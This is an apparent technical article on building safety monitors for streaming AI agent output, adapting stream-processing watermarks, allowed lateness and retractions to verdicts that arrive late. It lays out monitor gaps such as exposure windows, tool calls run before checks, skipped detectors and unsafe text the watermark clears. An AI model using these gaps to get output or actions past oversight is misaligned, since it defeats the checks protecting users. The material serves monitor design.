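# Designing safety monitors for agent output when verdicts arrive late

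## Why safety verdicts trail what an agent writes and does

A safety monitor checks whether what an AI model writes and does is safe. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use monitors to catch harmful instructions, leaked personal data and dangerous actions. Most of these products stream their output, so users see the start of an answer while the model is still producing the rest. The monitor can judge text only after the model has produced it, and judging takes time, so the verdict often arrives after a person has read the text or a program has acted on it.

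Engineers faced a similar problem earlier with stream processors, which compute results over data that never ends, such as payments or sensor readings. A stream processor publishes results before all the data is in. It keeps a watermark, an estimate of how complete its input is, and can send a retraction when late data changes a result already published. Both ideas apply to monitors with late verdicts, but imperfectly, because an agent's output goes to people and tools as well as databases.

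### Tokens and tool calls

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words, or one paragraph. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and everything written so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Later tokens do not exist yet, so a monitor cannot look ahead to the end of a sentence.

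An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, which are programs it can call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments. The developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before it continues. Some tools only look things up, while others have side effects, such as sending an email, writing a file or updating a record.

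An agent's output stream is the ordered sequence of its text and tool calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, text about checking the weather in San Francisco arrives first, in pieces of a word or less. A call to the get_weather tool follows, and its only argument, the city name, arrives in several fragments, one of which ends partway through "Francisco". The receiving program can't use the request until the call is complete.

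### Monitors, detectors and verdicts

A monitor contains one or more detectors. A detector can be a fixed rule, a human reviewer or a classifier, and the usual classifier is a guardrail model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a guardrail model's job as reading a piece of content and deciding whether it is safe and, if it isn't, which policy it breaks. A verdict is a detector's judgment on a stated stretch of the output stream, such as "tokens 1 to 100 are safe." The verdict has to state the stretch because, while the stream is still growing, "safe" alone doesn't show how much of it the detector had read.

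Guardrail models can also check the user's prompt. Timing is easier to manage for these checks because the prompt is complete when the check begins, and Artificial Analysis notes that a product can often hide the delay by checking before or alongside the main request. Checks on output may force the product to hold text back.

Lag is how far verdicts trail the output, measured in text or time. Exposure is the output that reaches a consumer before its verdict arrives. A consumer is whatever receives the output, such as a screen, a database, another model or a tool.

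### Where the lag comes from

Some verdicts lag because the model has not yet written the context they depend on. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that has reached "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector that looks for already unsafe content may pass this, since the forbidden part has yet to appear.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured how much of a response detectors need to read before they flag it as unsafe. Their own detector reads a response sentence by sentence. On a test set that includes models' written reasoning, it flagged 55% of unsafe responses by the end of the first sentence and 90% by the end of the second. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model given the same task without special training, flagged 19% after one sentence and needed six to reach 89%. The test set favours SentGuard, which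 was trained on data built in the same way, but every detector they tried flagged more unsafe responses as it read more sentences. Faster hardware would not remove this need for more text. The problem is more acute for tool calls, because no detector can properly judge a command to delete a file before it has the file's name.

The detector also takes time to run, and how much varies widely. Kavumba and colleagues timed streaming classifiers at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two detectors that check each step of an agent, where the agent alone takes 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3, a small classifier, took 0.15 seconds. The Safety Sentry detector took 1.57 seconds, mainly because it writes out a decision with reasons, which a language model must generate token by token. Its output averaged about 78 tokens, against three for Llama Guard. *Benchmarking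 Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests safety checks for simulated robots. A rule-based detector added almost no time to a task, while one that reasons over every low-level action added 22.81 seconds.

Companies still use slow detectors. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes Safety Reasoner, an internal classifier that reasons from a written policy and takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. Smaller classifiers select what it should read. OpenAI also sometimes accepts a later verdict to give users a better experience. It runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user does not wait, and intervenes afterwards if the classifier finds something unsafe.

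A request may also have to wait in a queue before the detector starts on it. Published timings can leave out this wait. Artificial Analysis sent its guardrail models one request at a time, which is a fair way to compare models but a poor guide to delays on a busy service. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports timings under load. At 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. The system is also designed to keep oversized inputs from slowing other checks. Check times stay flat over this range because the hardware can handle the load. When requests arrive faster than the hardware can process them, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts.

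Human review is the slowest step in detection. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they appear to be at serious risk of harming themselves. An automated system flags the conversation, and a small team of trained people reviews it before any notification goes out. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. An agent writing continuously at 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 tokens in a full hour. The automated detector's output also affects how long human review takes. When Llama Guard returns a bare "unsafe", an operator has to go through the whole record again. Safety Sentry gives the operator a reason and a question to answer, which may well be worth its extra second and a half of computing.

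### A timeline at 50 tokens a second

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second, and a detector judges its output in 100-token chunks, taking 1 second per chunk, with no queue and no human reviewer. That writing speed is ordinary for 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

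| Time | Tokens written | Event | Tokens without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | The agent starts writing | 0 |
| 2 s | 100 | The first chunk is full and the detector starts on it | 100 |
| 3 s | 150 | Verdict on tokens 1–100 | 150, falling to 50 |
| 4 s | 200 | The second chunk is full and the detector starts on it | 100 |
| 5 s | 250 | Verdict on tokens 101–200 | 150, falling to 50 |

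The first token of a chunk gets its verdict about 3 seconds after the agent wrote it, and the agent writes about 150 tokens in that time. Filling the chunk takes 2 of those seconds and running the detector takes 1. The last token of the chunk waits only 1 second. In general, if each chunk has n tokens, the agent writes r tokens a second and the detector takes d seconds, the oldest token waits n/r + d seconds, and n + rd tokens lack a verdict just before the verdict arrives.

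By the formula, even a detector that took no time would leave a lag of 2 seconds here, so smaller chunks would help more than a faster detector. Yu and colleagues use chunks of about 10 tokens and a detector that takes 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, that would mean a wait of about a quarter of a second and 12 tokens without a verdict, but chunks that small require ten times as many checks.

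A faster model shortens the oldest token's wait for a verdict but writes more tokens before the verdict arrives. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces a service that writes up to 750 tokens a second. At that speed, with the same 100-token chunks and 1-second detector, the oldest token would wait only 1.13 seconds, but the model would have written 850 tokens by then. Seven or eight chunks would fill during each check, so the operator would need about eight copies of the detector to avoid a queue.

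### Releasing at once or holding back

The operator has two options in the 3 seconds before the first verdict. One is to release the text as the agent writes it. The reader notices no delay, but up to 150 tokens, or about 110 words, appear on the screen before any verdict arrives. Kavumba and colleagues call this period an exposure window. If the first verdict is "unsafe", the reader has already seen the whole first chunk and half of the second.

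The other option is to hold the text in a gate, a component that keeps back output or actions until they reach a required state. The screen then stays empty for 3 seconds, after which a paragraph appears every 2 seconds. The reader notices the delay mostly at the beginning. A 1,000-token response takes 20 seconds to write, and its last paragraph appears 1 second later.

This holds only if the model keeps writing while the detector works. If it stops after every chunk to wait for the verdict, the ten checks add 10 seconds and the response ends at 30. Yu and colleagues made the same comparison by replaying 160-token responses in 16 chunks. Pausing for each check added a total of 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added only the 36 milliseconds of the final check, at writing speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model filled a chunk slightly faster than the detector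 could judge one, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

Developers must also choose whether to hold each tool call until the detector returns a verdict. The loop in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs each tool when Claude calls it, and a developer who wants a person to approve calls first has to write the loop by hand. Holding every call slows the agent down. The 50 test cases in *SAFETY SENTRY* contain 277 tool-use steps, or five to six per case, so a detector that takes 1.57 seconds per step adds nearly 9 seconds to the agent's own working time of about 21 seconds. Without the hold, the agent can send an email before the detector has finished checking the request. Developers don't have this choice for some tools, because Anthropic runs web searches and code on its own servers, and these usually finish before the developer's program receives any record of the call.

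### Unjudged, cleared and final

Released output is unjudged until every required detector has given a first verdict on it. The verdict watermark is the position up to which all of them have done so, and it never moves back. Output behind the watermark is cleared if no detector has objected, but a later verdict can still cause a retraction, which is a message withdrawing output that consumers have already received. The later verdict might come from a human reviewer or from a detector that rechecks the chunk together with what followed. Cleared output becomes final after a set period called the allowed verdict lateness. In the timeline, tokens 1 to 100 are cleared at 3 seconds, while tokens 101 to 150 are unjudged. With an allowed verdict lateness of 10 seconds, the first 100 tokens become final at 13 seconds. Final output may still be unsafe, because "final" means only that no retraction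 will follow.

The choice of required detectors determines how quickly the rest of the system can proceed. If one of them is a reviewer who takes an hour to return a verdict, the watermark can go an hour without advancing.

How much a retraction can repair depends on what the consumer has already done with the output. An interface can remove text from the screen, but a person who has read it still knows what it said. Stored data is easy to delete in one place, but other programs may have copied it or computed new records from it. An action such as sending an email or making a payment changes something outside the system, and it can only be undone by a second action, if one exists.

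A late verdict also differs from a wrong one. Kavumba and colleagues ran their largest detector on 813 unsafe responses and counted a warning as on time if it came by the end of the sentence that the test's labels mark as unsafe. The warning was on time for 92.6% of responses, late for 2.5% and never came for 4.9%. This standard is lenient for a product that releases text at once, since the reader may have seen nearly all of the unsafe sentence before the warning. The detector also wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless responses in a separate test full of innocent text that resembles unsafe text. Holding back every response until it was complete would have blocked the about 20 responses flagged late, but none of the 40 that the detector missed.

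## Watermarks in Dataflow and Flink

Apache Flink, which is open source, and Google Cloud Dataflow, a commercial service, are two widely used stream processors. Both use watermarks to determine when a result is ready. With some changes, watermarks can also track how much of an agent's output a safety monitor has processed.

### Event time and processing time

Every record in a stream has an event time, when the thing it describes happened (such as a customer paying), and a processing time, when a given step of the system handles the record. Which one a program uses can change even an hourly total. Apache Flink's *Timely Stream Processing* gives the example of a program that starts at 9:15. If it groups records by processing time, its first "hour" holds whatever it handles between 9:15 and 10:00, even if some of those events happened the day before. Grouping by event time puts each event in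 the hour when it happened.

Records arrive out of order because they come from many machines by different routes, and any machine or route can slow down while the others work normally. Some delays have no practical limit. *The Dataflow Model*, a 2015 paper by Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues on the design behind Google's service, gives the example of someone watching videos offline on a phone in the wilderness. The phone uploads its viewing records when it next has a connection, and the system cannot know when that will be.

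### What a watermark means

A watermark is a timestamp that moves forward as data comes in. A watermark of 12:00 means every record with an event time up to 12:00 has arrived. *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems* (Akidau, Begoli and colleagues, 2021) uses an online auction as an example. Bids made before the deadline can reach the system after it, so a program that picked the winner when its own clock reached the deadline might miss the highest bid. Instead, the program waits until the watermark passes the deadline and then announces one winner.

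Some results are hard to produce without a signal like a watermark. For example, a website's operator may want an alert when visits suddenly drop, but a program that only counts the records it has received can't distinguish a drop in visits from a delay in the records. Watermarks also show when a program can delete old data, which it must do eventually because the stream never ends.

The formal definition covers one step of the processing. Let p(i) be the processing time at which record i arrives at that step, and e(i) the record's event time. A watermark is a function w that assigns an event time w(t) to each moment t of processing time and meets three conditions:

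- Monotonicity: w never moves backwards.
- Conformance: w(p(i)) < e(i) for every record i.
- Liveness: w has no upper bound, so it eventually passes any given time.

Conformance requires the watermark to be earlier than a record's event time when the record arrives. If a payment made at 12:03 arrives at 12:07, the watermark at 12:07 must still be earlier than 12:03. The first two conditions together guarantee completeness, so once the watermark reaches 12:00, no record from 12:00 or earlier can still arrive. The watermark never moves back, so it will be at 12:00 or later when the next record arrives, and conformance then requires that record's event time to be later than 12:00. Liveness rules out a watermark that meets the other two conditions by never moving.

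The definition sets no limit on how far the watermark lags behind the clock, t − w(t). Such a limit would require every record to arrive within some fixed delay b, so that p(i) − e(i) < b, but records from the phone in the wilderness would arrive later than that.

### Perfect and heuristic watermarks

A watermark is perfect if it meets the conformance condition and heuristic if it only approximates it. A perfect watermark is possible when the system knows what could still arrive. Akidau and colleagues describe web servers that write to a fixed set of logs, each in order of time. Nothing older than a log's latest entry can still appear in that log, so the program uses the earliest of the logs' latest timestamps, minus one unit in case the next record has the same timestamp. If three logs have reached 12:05, 12:03 and 12:09, the watermark is just before 12:03.

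For sources like mobile phones, the system has to estimate the watermark. A simple method assumes that no record will arrive more than a fixed time behind the newest one. The sample code in Apache Flink's *Generating Watermarks* allows 3.5 seconds. Akidau and colleagues found that fixed allowances work badly because they delay results needlessly when the system is running well and are too short when something goes wrong. They had better results from tracking recent delays, fitting a distribution to them and setting the watermark to cover, for example, 99.9% of records, which leaves about one in a thousand late if the fit is good.

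In the paper's running example, a team game with web and mobile players, a score from 11:59 arrives late, after the watermark for mobile players has reached 12:00. The watermark cannot move back, so the program has to discard the score or correct a total it has already published.

### Taking the minimum over several inputs

A processing step often reads from several inputs, each with its own watermark. The step's own watermark is the smallest of these. If its inputs are at 12:10, 12:04 and 12:07, the step is at 12:04, because a record from 12:05 could still arrive on the second input. Dataflow also accounts for records the step has received but not yet processed. In Flink, a step sends all the results that a watermark triggers before it sends the watermark, so a receiver that gets the 12:04 watermark already has the results that depended on it.

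A step's watermark is the minimum across its inputs, so a single overloaded step can hold back the watermark of every step after it. An input with no data can do the same. If one of the logs belongs to a shop that closes at night, its latest timestamp stays at closing time, and so does the watermark of every step that reads it. Flink lets developers set a timeout, such as one minute, after which it treats an input with no new data as idle and leaves it out of the minimum. In Dataflow, a source with nothing to deliver keeps publishing a watermark that follows the current time.

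Flink's timeout assumes that a silent input has no data. If that assumption is wrong, the watermark moves too far and the input's records are late when they appear. *FLIP-180*, a Flink design proposal, warns developers of this risk. It also distinguishes an input that is temporarily silent from one that has finished. A finished input sends the highest possible watermark, so it can never hold the others back and needs no timeout.

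The Apache Flink bug report *Incorrect watermark idleness timeout accounting when subtask is backpressured/blocked* describes how Flink could wrongly treat a paused input as idle. Flink can pause an input that runs too far ahead of the others, and the idleness timeout used to count that pause as silence. In the report's example, input A has reached 1,042 seconds and input B 1,000. The gap exceeds the permitted 30 seconds, so Flink pauses A. A's timeout then expires while Flink processes a large batch of B's records from around 1,000 seconds. B's next records jump to about 5,000 seconds, and the watermark jumps too because Flink now leaves A out of the minimum. When Flink lets A continue from 1,042 seconds, it drops A's records as late. The developers fixed this by no longer counting time when an input is blocked towards the timeout.

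Another Apache Flink bug report describes a similar failure at the start of a job. A fast input's watermark could arrive while Flink still treated the slow input as idle. Most one-second totals came out at 1,000 records instead of 2,000.

### Flink and Cloud Dataflow compared

Flink sends watermarks through the same channels as the data, as special messages between the records. In Dataflow, each worker process regularly reports its watermark to a central service, which computes the minimum for each step and passes it to the steps that follow. Dataflow also saves watermarks to permanent storage. The extra network trip and the saving take time, but they make recovery easier because a replacement worker can continue from the saved watermark. When a Flink worker fails, the whole pipeline stops and returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and its watermarks restart from the earliest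 possible time.

Akidau and colleagues measured the delay by running the same program, written in the Apache Beam framework, on both systems. The program grouped messages into one-second windows and measured how long after the end of each window its result came out. It did this three times in a row, each time after a shuffle, which redistributes messages among the system's workers.

| | Flink | Cloud Dataflow |
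|---|---|---|
| Median delay added by each shuffle | About 100 ms | About 500–1,000 ms |
| From 4 to 128 workers, at 1,000 messages a second | Slightly longer delay | Shorter delay |
| From 10,000 to 100,000 messages a second, with 128 workers | From 105 to 140 ms | Longer delay, mostly from the shuffle itself |
| More shuffles in a row | Longer delay, especially with many workers | No significant change |

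The Dataflow figures come from a tuned system. With the default settings, every configuration took about 3 seconds per shuffle, because the service collected watermark updates into batches before passing them on. After tuning, the watermarks added little delay, and most of what remained came from the shuffle, during which Dataflow saves each message. The paper hypothesizes that Flink slows down in long pipelines because the volume of watermark messages may overload the part of the system that handles them.

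These results are for software from early 2021. The test also left out an important difficulty, late records, because the program created its own timestamps. The figures therefore cover the time it takes to pass watermarks along but not the wait for delayed records, which can be much longer.

An extra 100 milliseconds would hardly matter to a safety monitor whose detector takes a second per check, but it would matter more with the SentGuard detector, which takes 36 milliseconds. In the earlier timeline, Dataflow's default delay would double the wait for the agent's first token from 3 seconds to 6. A monitor that runs on one machine can avoid most of these delays by computing the minimum in memory.

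### From late records to late verdicts

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks software against formal rules while it runs, already treat monitoring as a kind of stream processing. *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems* (Basin, Gras and colleagues) presents a framework built on Flink that checks events from many machines at once. *POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) describes a monitor that accepts events in any order and gives each verdict as soon as the evidence allows.

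In Klaedtke's example, nobody may issue two tickets within 100 milliseconds. The events carry sequence numbers, so POLÍMON can detect that event 4 is missing when event 5 arrives. Event 5 shows that Bob has issued two tickets 88 milliseconds apart. POLÍMON reports this violation at once, since nothing in event 4 could change it. Charlie issued a ticket in event 3, and event 6 shows that well over 100 milliseconds have passed since then. POLÍMON still can't rule out a violation by Charlie, because event 4 might be another of Charlie's tickets. When event 4 arrives, it is a second ticket from Charlie, issued 12 milliseconds after the first.

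A safety monitor can likewise act on an "unsafe" verdict immediately. It only has to wait for the missing verdicts before clearing an output. The comparison is imperfect because POLÍMON's verdicts follow logically from the events, if the events are genuine, while a detector's "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

Another difference is that POLÍMON's events arrive out of order, whereas an agent's text arrives in order. Position in the output stream, counted in characters for example, can therefore replace event time. The verdicts still arrive late and out of order, because some detectors are faster than others and several copies of one detector may be working on different chunks at once.

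Apache Flink's *FLIP-467* proposes a general watermark that can carry any whole number, so it can measure something other than time. A step combines the numbers from its inputs by taking the minimum, unless the developer chooses another rule.

### The verdict watermark

To compute the verdict watermark, the monitor first needs each detector's position, which is the furthest point before which the detector has judged all the output. Suppose a detector works in chunks of 200 characters and has finished chunks 1, 2 and 4. Its position is 400, because chunk 3 has no verdict yet. Once that verdict arrives, the position moves to 800.

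The verdict watermark is the minimum of these positions over all the required detectors. If c_d(t) is the position of detector d at time t, the verdict watermark is

V(t) = min c_d(t), taken over every required detector d.

If three detectors have judged an agent's output up to positions 900, 640 and 780, the verdict watermark is 640. If the agent has written 1,000 characters, the last 360 count as unjudged, even though two of the detectors have read past 640. If the slowest detector then advances to 950, the watermark moves only to 780, the third detector's position. Microsoft's Azure service gives developers a position of this kind, called check_offset.

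All detectors must measure position in the same unit, so one that counts tokens must convert its results to characters. A detector that has not reported yet counts as being at position 0. A developer using the generalised watermarks in Apache Flink's proposal would have to request this behaviour, because by default a step combines the values it has without waiting for every input. With that default, two fast detectors could clear text before the third had reported.

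Some detectors check only tool calls. When the agent writes ordinary text, these detectors must still report that they have moved past it, much as a Dataflow source keeps advancing its watermark when it has no data. Otherwise they hold back the verdict watermark, and the monitor cannot distinguish an idle detector from a stuck one.

### How far the analogy holds

A verdict watermark is in one way more dependable than a watermark for phone data, because the monitor can compute it exactly from how much the agent has written and which verdicts are still pending. Once the watermark passes a position, every required detector has returned a verdict on the text there, so any later verdict is a reassessment. It is harder to guarantee that the watermark will keep advancing, since a detector can crash or hang.

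A watermark shows that text has been checked, not that it is safe. If a detector flags characters 300 to 350 as unsafe, the watermark still moves past 350 because the detector has judged them. A consumer that looked only at the watermark would treat the flagged text as cleared. The monitor should therefore send every objection before any watermark that covers it, just as a Flink step sends its results before the watermark. The watermark also moves past text that the detector misjudges. A watermark based on Kavumba and colleagues' detector would have moved past the 40 unsafe responses that the detector missed.

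One stuck detector freezes the watermark for the whole monitor, even if all the other detectors keep up. The fault is easy to find. Akidau and colleagues recommend looking for the first delayed watermark in a pipeline, which in a monitor means looking for the detector with the lowest position.

The operator could drop the stuck detector to get the watermark moving again. In the example above, dropping the detector at 640 moves the watermark to 780 and clears another 140 characters. If that detector was the only one checking for personal data, those 140 characters are cleared without that check. The consumer receives only the new watermark, which doesn't show that a check was skipped. A better design would list the detectors behind each watermark, so that a consumer that depends on the missing check could keep waiting.

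Dropping detectors automatically after a timeout carries the same risk as Flink's idle timeout. A detector that is waiting in a queue or taking longer on a difficult passage looks the same as one that has crashed, and the text may be cleared before it returns a verdict. In Flink, this mistake led to lost records and wrong totals. A monitor that similarly ignored late verdicts could discard the only warning about a dangerous passage.

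The restored detector is still at character 640, so including it again would pull the watermark back from 780. The monitor has to keep the watermark at 780 until the detector catches up, and treat the detector's verdicts on characters 641 to 780 as corrections, because consumers may already have relied on that text.

### Why the stream needs an end marker

Suppose a detector judges a response in chunks of 200 characters, and the response ends after 1,130. After five chunks, the watermark is at 1,000. The last 130 characters never fill a chunk, so the detector waits for more text and the watermark stays there. The detector could treat a long silence as the end of the response, but the agent might only be waiting for a slow tool. The agent might then resume in the middle of a sentence that the detector has already judged as complete.

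Flink marks the end of a stream explicitly. *FLIP-147* (Gao, Wysakowicz and Tsang, 2022) explains that a source with no more records first sends the highest possible watermark, which triggers every result still waiting for event time to advance. The source then sends a separate message, EndOfData, and a step with two inputs waits for this message from both before it finishes. When someone stops a job that they expect to resume, Flink sends no final watermark, and EndOfData carries a flag that keeps later steps from finalizing their calculations.

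An agent's output stream needs the same distinction, since agents often pause for a tool's result or a person's approval. The agent's software should send an end marker only when the response is finished, and the marker should give the response's total length, here 1,130 characters. The detector can then judge the short last chunk. A watermark of 1,130 then means that every required detector has judged the whole response and no more output will follow. If the connection breaks before the marker arrives, the consumer can't determine whether the response was complete, even if the watermark has reached the last character received.

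## Late data and corrections in Beam and Flink

A stream processor can drop records that arrive behind its watermark, set them aside, or use them to correct a result it has already published. In 2015, the Dataflow paper described ways to make such corrections. Apache Beam, the open-source framework that continues Dataflow's programming model, offers some of them, and so does Flink. The operator of a safety monitor has similar choices when a reviewer overturns a verdict on text that people have already read.

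### Early, on-time and late results

A program that adds up an endless stream usually divides it into windows, such as hours, and computes a total for each. A trigger is the rule for when to send a window's result. By default, Dataflow and Flink send it when the watermark passes the end of the window.

The model in Akidau and colleagues' Dataflow paper lets developers combine triggers, because a watermark can advance too early or too late. A program can send early results at regular intervals, an on-time result when the watermark passes, and a late result whenever a late record changes the total. The paper's running example groups ten numbers, which add up to 51, into two-minute windows and sums each window. The window from 12:02 to 12:04 holds 7, 3, 4 and 8. If a trigger fires every minute, the program sends early totals of 7 and 14, then an on-time total of 22.

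Other triggers fire after a set number of records, or once a set percentage of the input has arrived. Google's abuse detection programs relied heavily on percentages, because processing most of the data quickly was more useful to them than processing all of it slowly. A percentage trigger would be a poor rule for clearing an agent's output, since the one chunk without a verdict could be the dangerous one. Early results suit agent monitoring better, because a fast classifier can send a warning while the slower detectors are still working.

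### Allowed lateness

To send a late result, the program must still have the window's data. Flink's allowed lateness setting controls how long it keeps that data. Apache Flink's documentation on windows defines allowed lateness as how late a record can be before Flink drops it. The default is zero.

Suppose a Flink program adds up sales from 12:00 to 13:00 with an allowed lateness of 10 minutes. It publishes the total when the watermark reaches 13:00. If a sale from 12:50 arrives when the watermark is at 13:07, Flink adds it and sends a new total. If the watermark has already reached 13:12, Flink has deleted the window and drops the sale. The developer can instead have Flink send late records like this one to a side output, a separate stream that a person or another program can handle.

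The 10 minutes are measured in event time, so if the watermark stalls at 13:05 for an hour, the window stays open for that hour too. A monitor can't measure lateness this way, because its verdict watermark is measured in characters and stops moving when the response ends. Allowed verdict lateness is therefore measured in wall-clock time, starting when the monitor first clears the text.

A late result from Flink is easy to misread because it looks like any other result. Apart from a timestamp, it contains no information about its window unless the developer adds some. According to the documentation, the stream will contain several results for the same computation, and the developer has to handle the duplicates.

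### Three ways to refine a result

One of the paper's ten numbers is late. The window from 12:00 to 12:02 holds a 5 and a 9, but the 9 arrives after the watermark has passed 12:02, when the program has already sent 5 as the total. What it sends next depends on the mode:

- In discarding mode, the program forgets a window's contents after each result, so the next result covers only new records. It sends 9.
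- In accumulating mode, it keeps the contents and sends the new total, 14, which should replace the 5.
- In accumulating and retracting mode, it also keeps a copy of what it sent. It sends a retraction of the 5 and then the 14.

The other windows have totals of 22, 3 and 12. Suppose one consumer adds up every result it receives, while another counts the windows with totals below 10. The correct sum is 51, and the correct count is 1.

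| Mode | Results for the first window | Sum of all results | Windows below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | 5, then 9 | 51 | 3 |
| Accumulating | 5, then 14 | 56 | 2 |
| Accumulating and retracting | 5, then retract 5, then 14 | 51 | 1 |

In accumulating mode, the sum is wrong because it includes the 5 twice, once by itself and once as part of the 14. A database that overwrites the old total for each window would avoid this error. Discarding mode gives the right sum, but the second consumer wrongly counts the 5 and the 9 as two small windows. Only retraction gives both consumers the right answer. The paper's argument for retraction uses an example similar to the second case. A video company wants to find ads that people watch for less than five seconds in most viewing sessions, and phones that were offline can later upload data that changes a session's length.

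When a program groups records into sessions, which are bursts of activity with no gap longer than a minute, one late record can change several earlier results. On the same ten numbers, the program first reports sessions with sums of 5, 7 and 10. An 8 then arrives that connects the last two, so the program retracts the 7 and the 10 and sends 25. Next the late 9 connects the 5 to the 25, and the program retracts both and sends 39. If two chunks looked harmless separately but were later judged to together explain how to make a weapon, a monitor would similarly have to retract both, including the one that consumers had received much earlier.

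Some consumers can't use corrections. In their 2021 paper on watermarks, Akidau and colleagues give the example of an alert, which should be a single notification with the correct answer. The program should wait for the watermark before sending it, as in the auction example.

### Change messages in Flink SQL

Flink also lets developers write queries in SQL, the standard database language, and keeps each query's result table up to date as data arrives. Internally, the table is a stream of changes. Apache Flink's proposal for new SQL functions that read and write these streams describes four kinds of message:

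| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +I | Insert a new row |
| -U | Withdraw the old version of a row |
| +U | Add the new version of a row |
| -D | Delete a row |

The correction in the earlier example would be a -U message with the 5, then a +U message with the 14. An append stream contains only +I messages, so it can't correct anything. A retract stream uses all four labels, and each withdrawal repeats the whole row. An upsert stream leaves out -U. Its messages identify a row by a key, and the receiver overwrites whatever it has under that key. This takes fewer messages, but a receiver that needs the old value, say to subtract the 5 from a sum, must have stored it.

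Flink splits a correction into two messages because the old and new versions may have to go to different workers. *Flink SQL Secrets*, published by Ververica, which sells a Flink platform, shows how this can delete valid data. In its example, an update changes the level of the row with ID 1 from 10 to 20. The program looks up each level in a second table and divides this work by level, so one worker handles the messages about level 10 and another handles the message about level 20. The final table should receive the insertion of level 10, its withdrawal, and then level 20. If the second worker is faster, the withdrawal arrives last. A table that identifies rows only by ID then deletes row 1, even though the row now holds the valid level 20.

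To prevent this, Flink adds a step before the final table that stores the rows it has received and removes only the one that matches the withdrawal. Apache Flink (2026) reworked this step in version 2.3, released in June. It can now collect changes until the watermark advances and then apply them together, so the table never shows an intermediate state. According to Apache Flink's design proposal, the developers also considered attaching a 15-byte change ID to every row, but rejected the idea because the IDs would enlarge every record and consumers could still receive intermediate results.

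### Beam still has no retraction mode

The Dataflow paper treats retraction as necessary for some pipelines, but Apache Beam has never added it. As of July 30, 2026, *How do refinements relate?*, Beam's table of what each supported system can do, lists only discarding and accumulating. Retractions are "a core part of the model", according to Beam's ticket for the missing feature. The ticket also shows that adding them would take a lot of work, because operations such as sums would need a way to reverse themselves, developers' own functions would need a way to revert their output, and the systems that receive the results would have to accept retractions.

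In August 2019, Rui, who had written a prototype, argued on the Beam mailing list that a retraction mode would not break existing programs, because developers would have to choose it. In May 2026, ahmedabu98, a contributor on GitHub, proposed code that lets Beam records carry the same four labels as Flink's change messages. Beam 2.76.0 adds a source that reads changes from tables in Iceberg, a storage format for large datasets. Both help a program receive and pass on corrections from elsewhere, but they don't make Beam retract its own result when late data changes it. A developer who needs that has to store the earlier results and work out the corrections separately.

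Doing without retractions also causes problems. One Google billing team stopped using the company's internal stream processor and built its own system because the processor could not properly handle updates and retractions.

### What corrections cost

Handling late data requires extra storage because Flink keeps every window until its allowed lateness expires. For a sum, Flink stores only one number per window, but some computations need every record. With one-day windows that start every second, each record belongs to 86,400 windows, and Flink makes a copy for each. Retraction also requires storing a copy of every result the program has sent.

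The step that protects Flink's tables from reordered messages can need to store even more. If two products share the name "Football" and the table has one row per name, the row shows whichever quantity arrived last. If Flink later withdraws that quantity, it must restore the other product's, so it has to store every value that could become current again. Apache Flink's *Release Notes* for version 2.3 warn that keeping the full history "could blow up state". Flink now rejects such a query until the developer chooses to ignore conflicting rows, stop the program when a conflict occurs, or keep the full history as before.

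The second drawback is that every later step must be able to process the correction. A step that computes a sum can subtract the old value, but one that computes a maximum needs the other values to find the new maximum if the withdrawn value was the largest. Some steps accept no corrections at all. Alibaba Cloud's documentation for its Flink service, updated in March 2026, lists two: interval joins, which match records that occur close together in time, and over aggregations, which compute running totals. A query that puts either one after a step that issues corrections won't work.

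Language models make retractions harder. If a second model has summarized an agent's output and the monitor then retracts one paragraph, the second model has to summarize the remaining text again, and the new summary may differ even in parts the retraction didn't affect. The Dataflow paper notes that a simple implementation of retractions requires deterministic operations, which give the same result each time. With a model in the pipeline, the program has to store exactly what it sent, because running the model again might not reproduce it. It also has to record which parts of the agent's output each summary used, so that it can find the summaries to replace.

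### A reversal before or after the deadline

Suppose an agent sends a paragraph at 12:00:00, and by 12:00:02 the required detectors, all automated, have found it safe. A human reviewer also checks a sample of the output but isn't on the required list, so their review doesn't hold back the verdict watermark. The allowed verdict lateness is 10 minutes.

| Time | Event | State of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
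| 12:00:00 | The agent's text reaches the consumers | Unjudged |
| 12:00:02 | The last required verdict arrives | Cleared |
| 12:04:00 | The reviewer could reverse the verdict here, and the monitor would send a retraction | Cleared until the retraction |
| 12:10:02 | The allowed verdict lateness ends without a reversal | Final |
| 12:15:00 | The reviewer reverses the verdict, and the monitor files an incident record | Still final |

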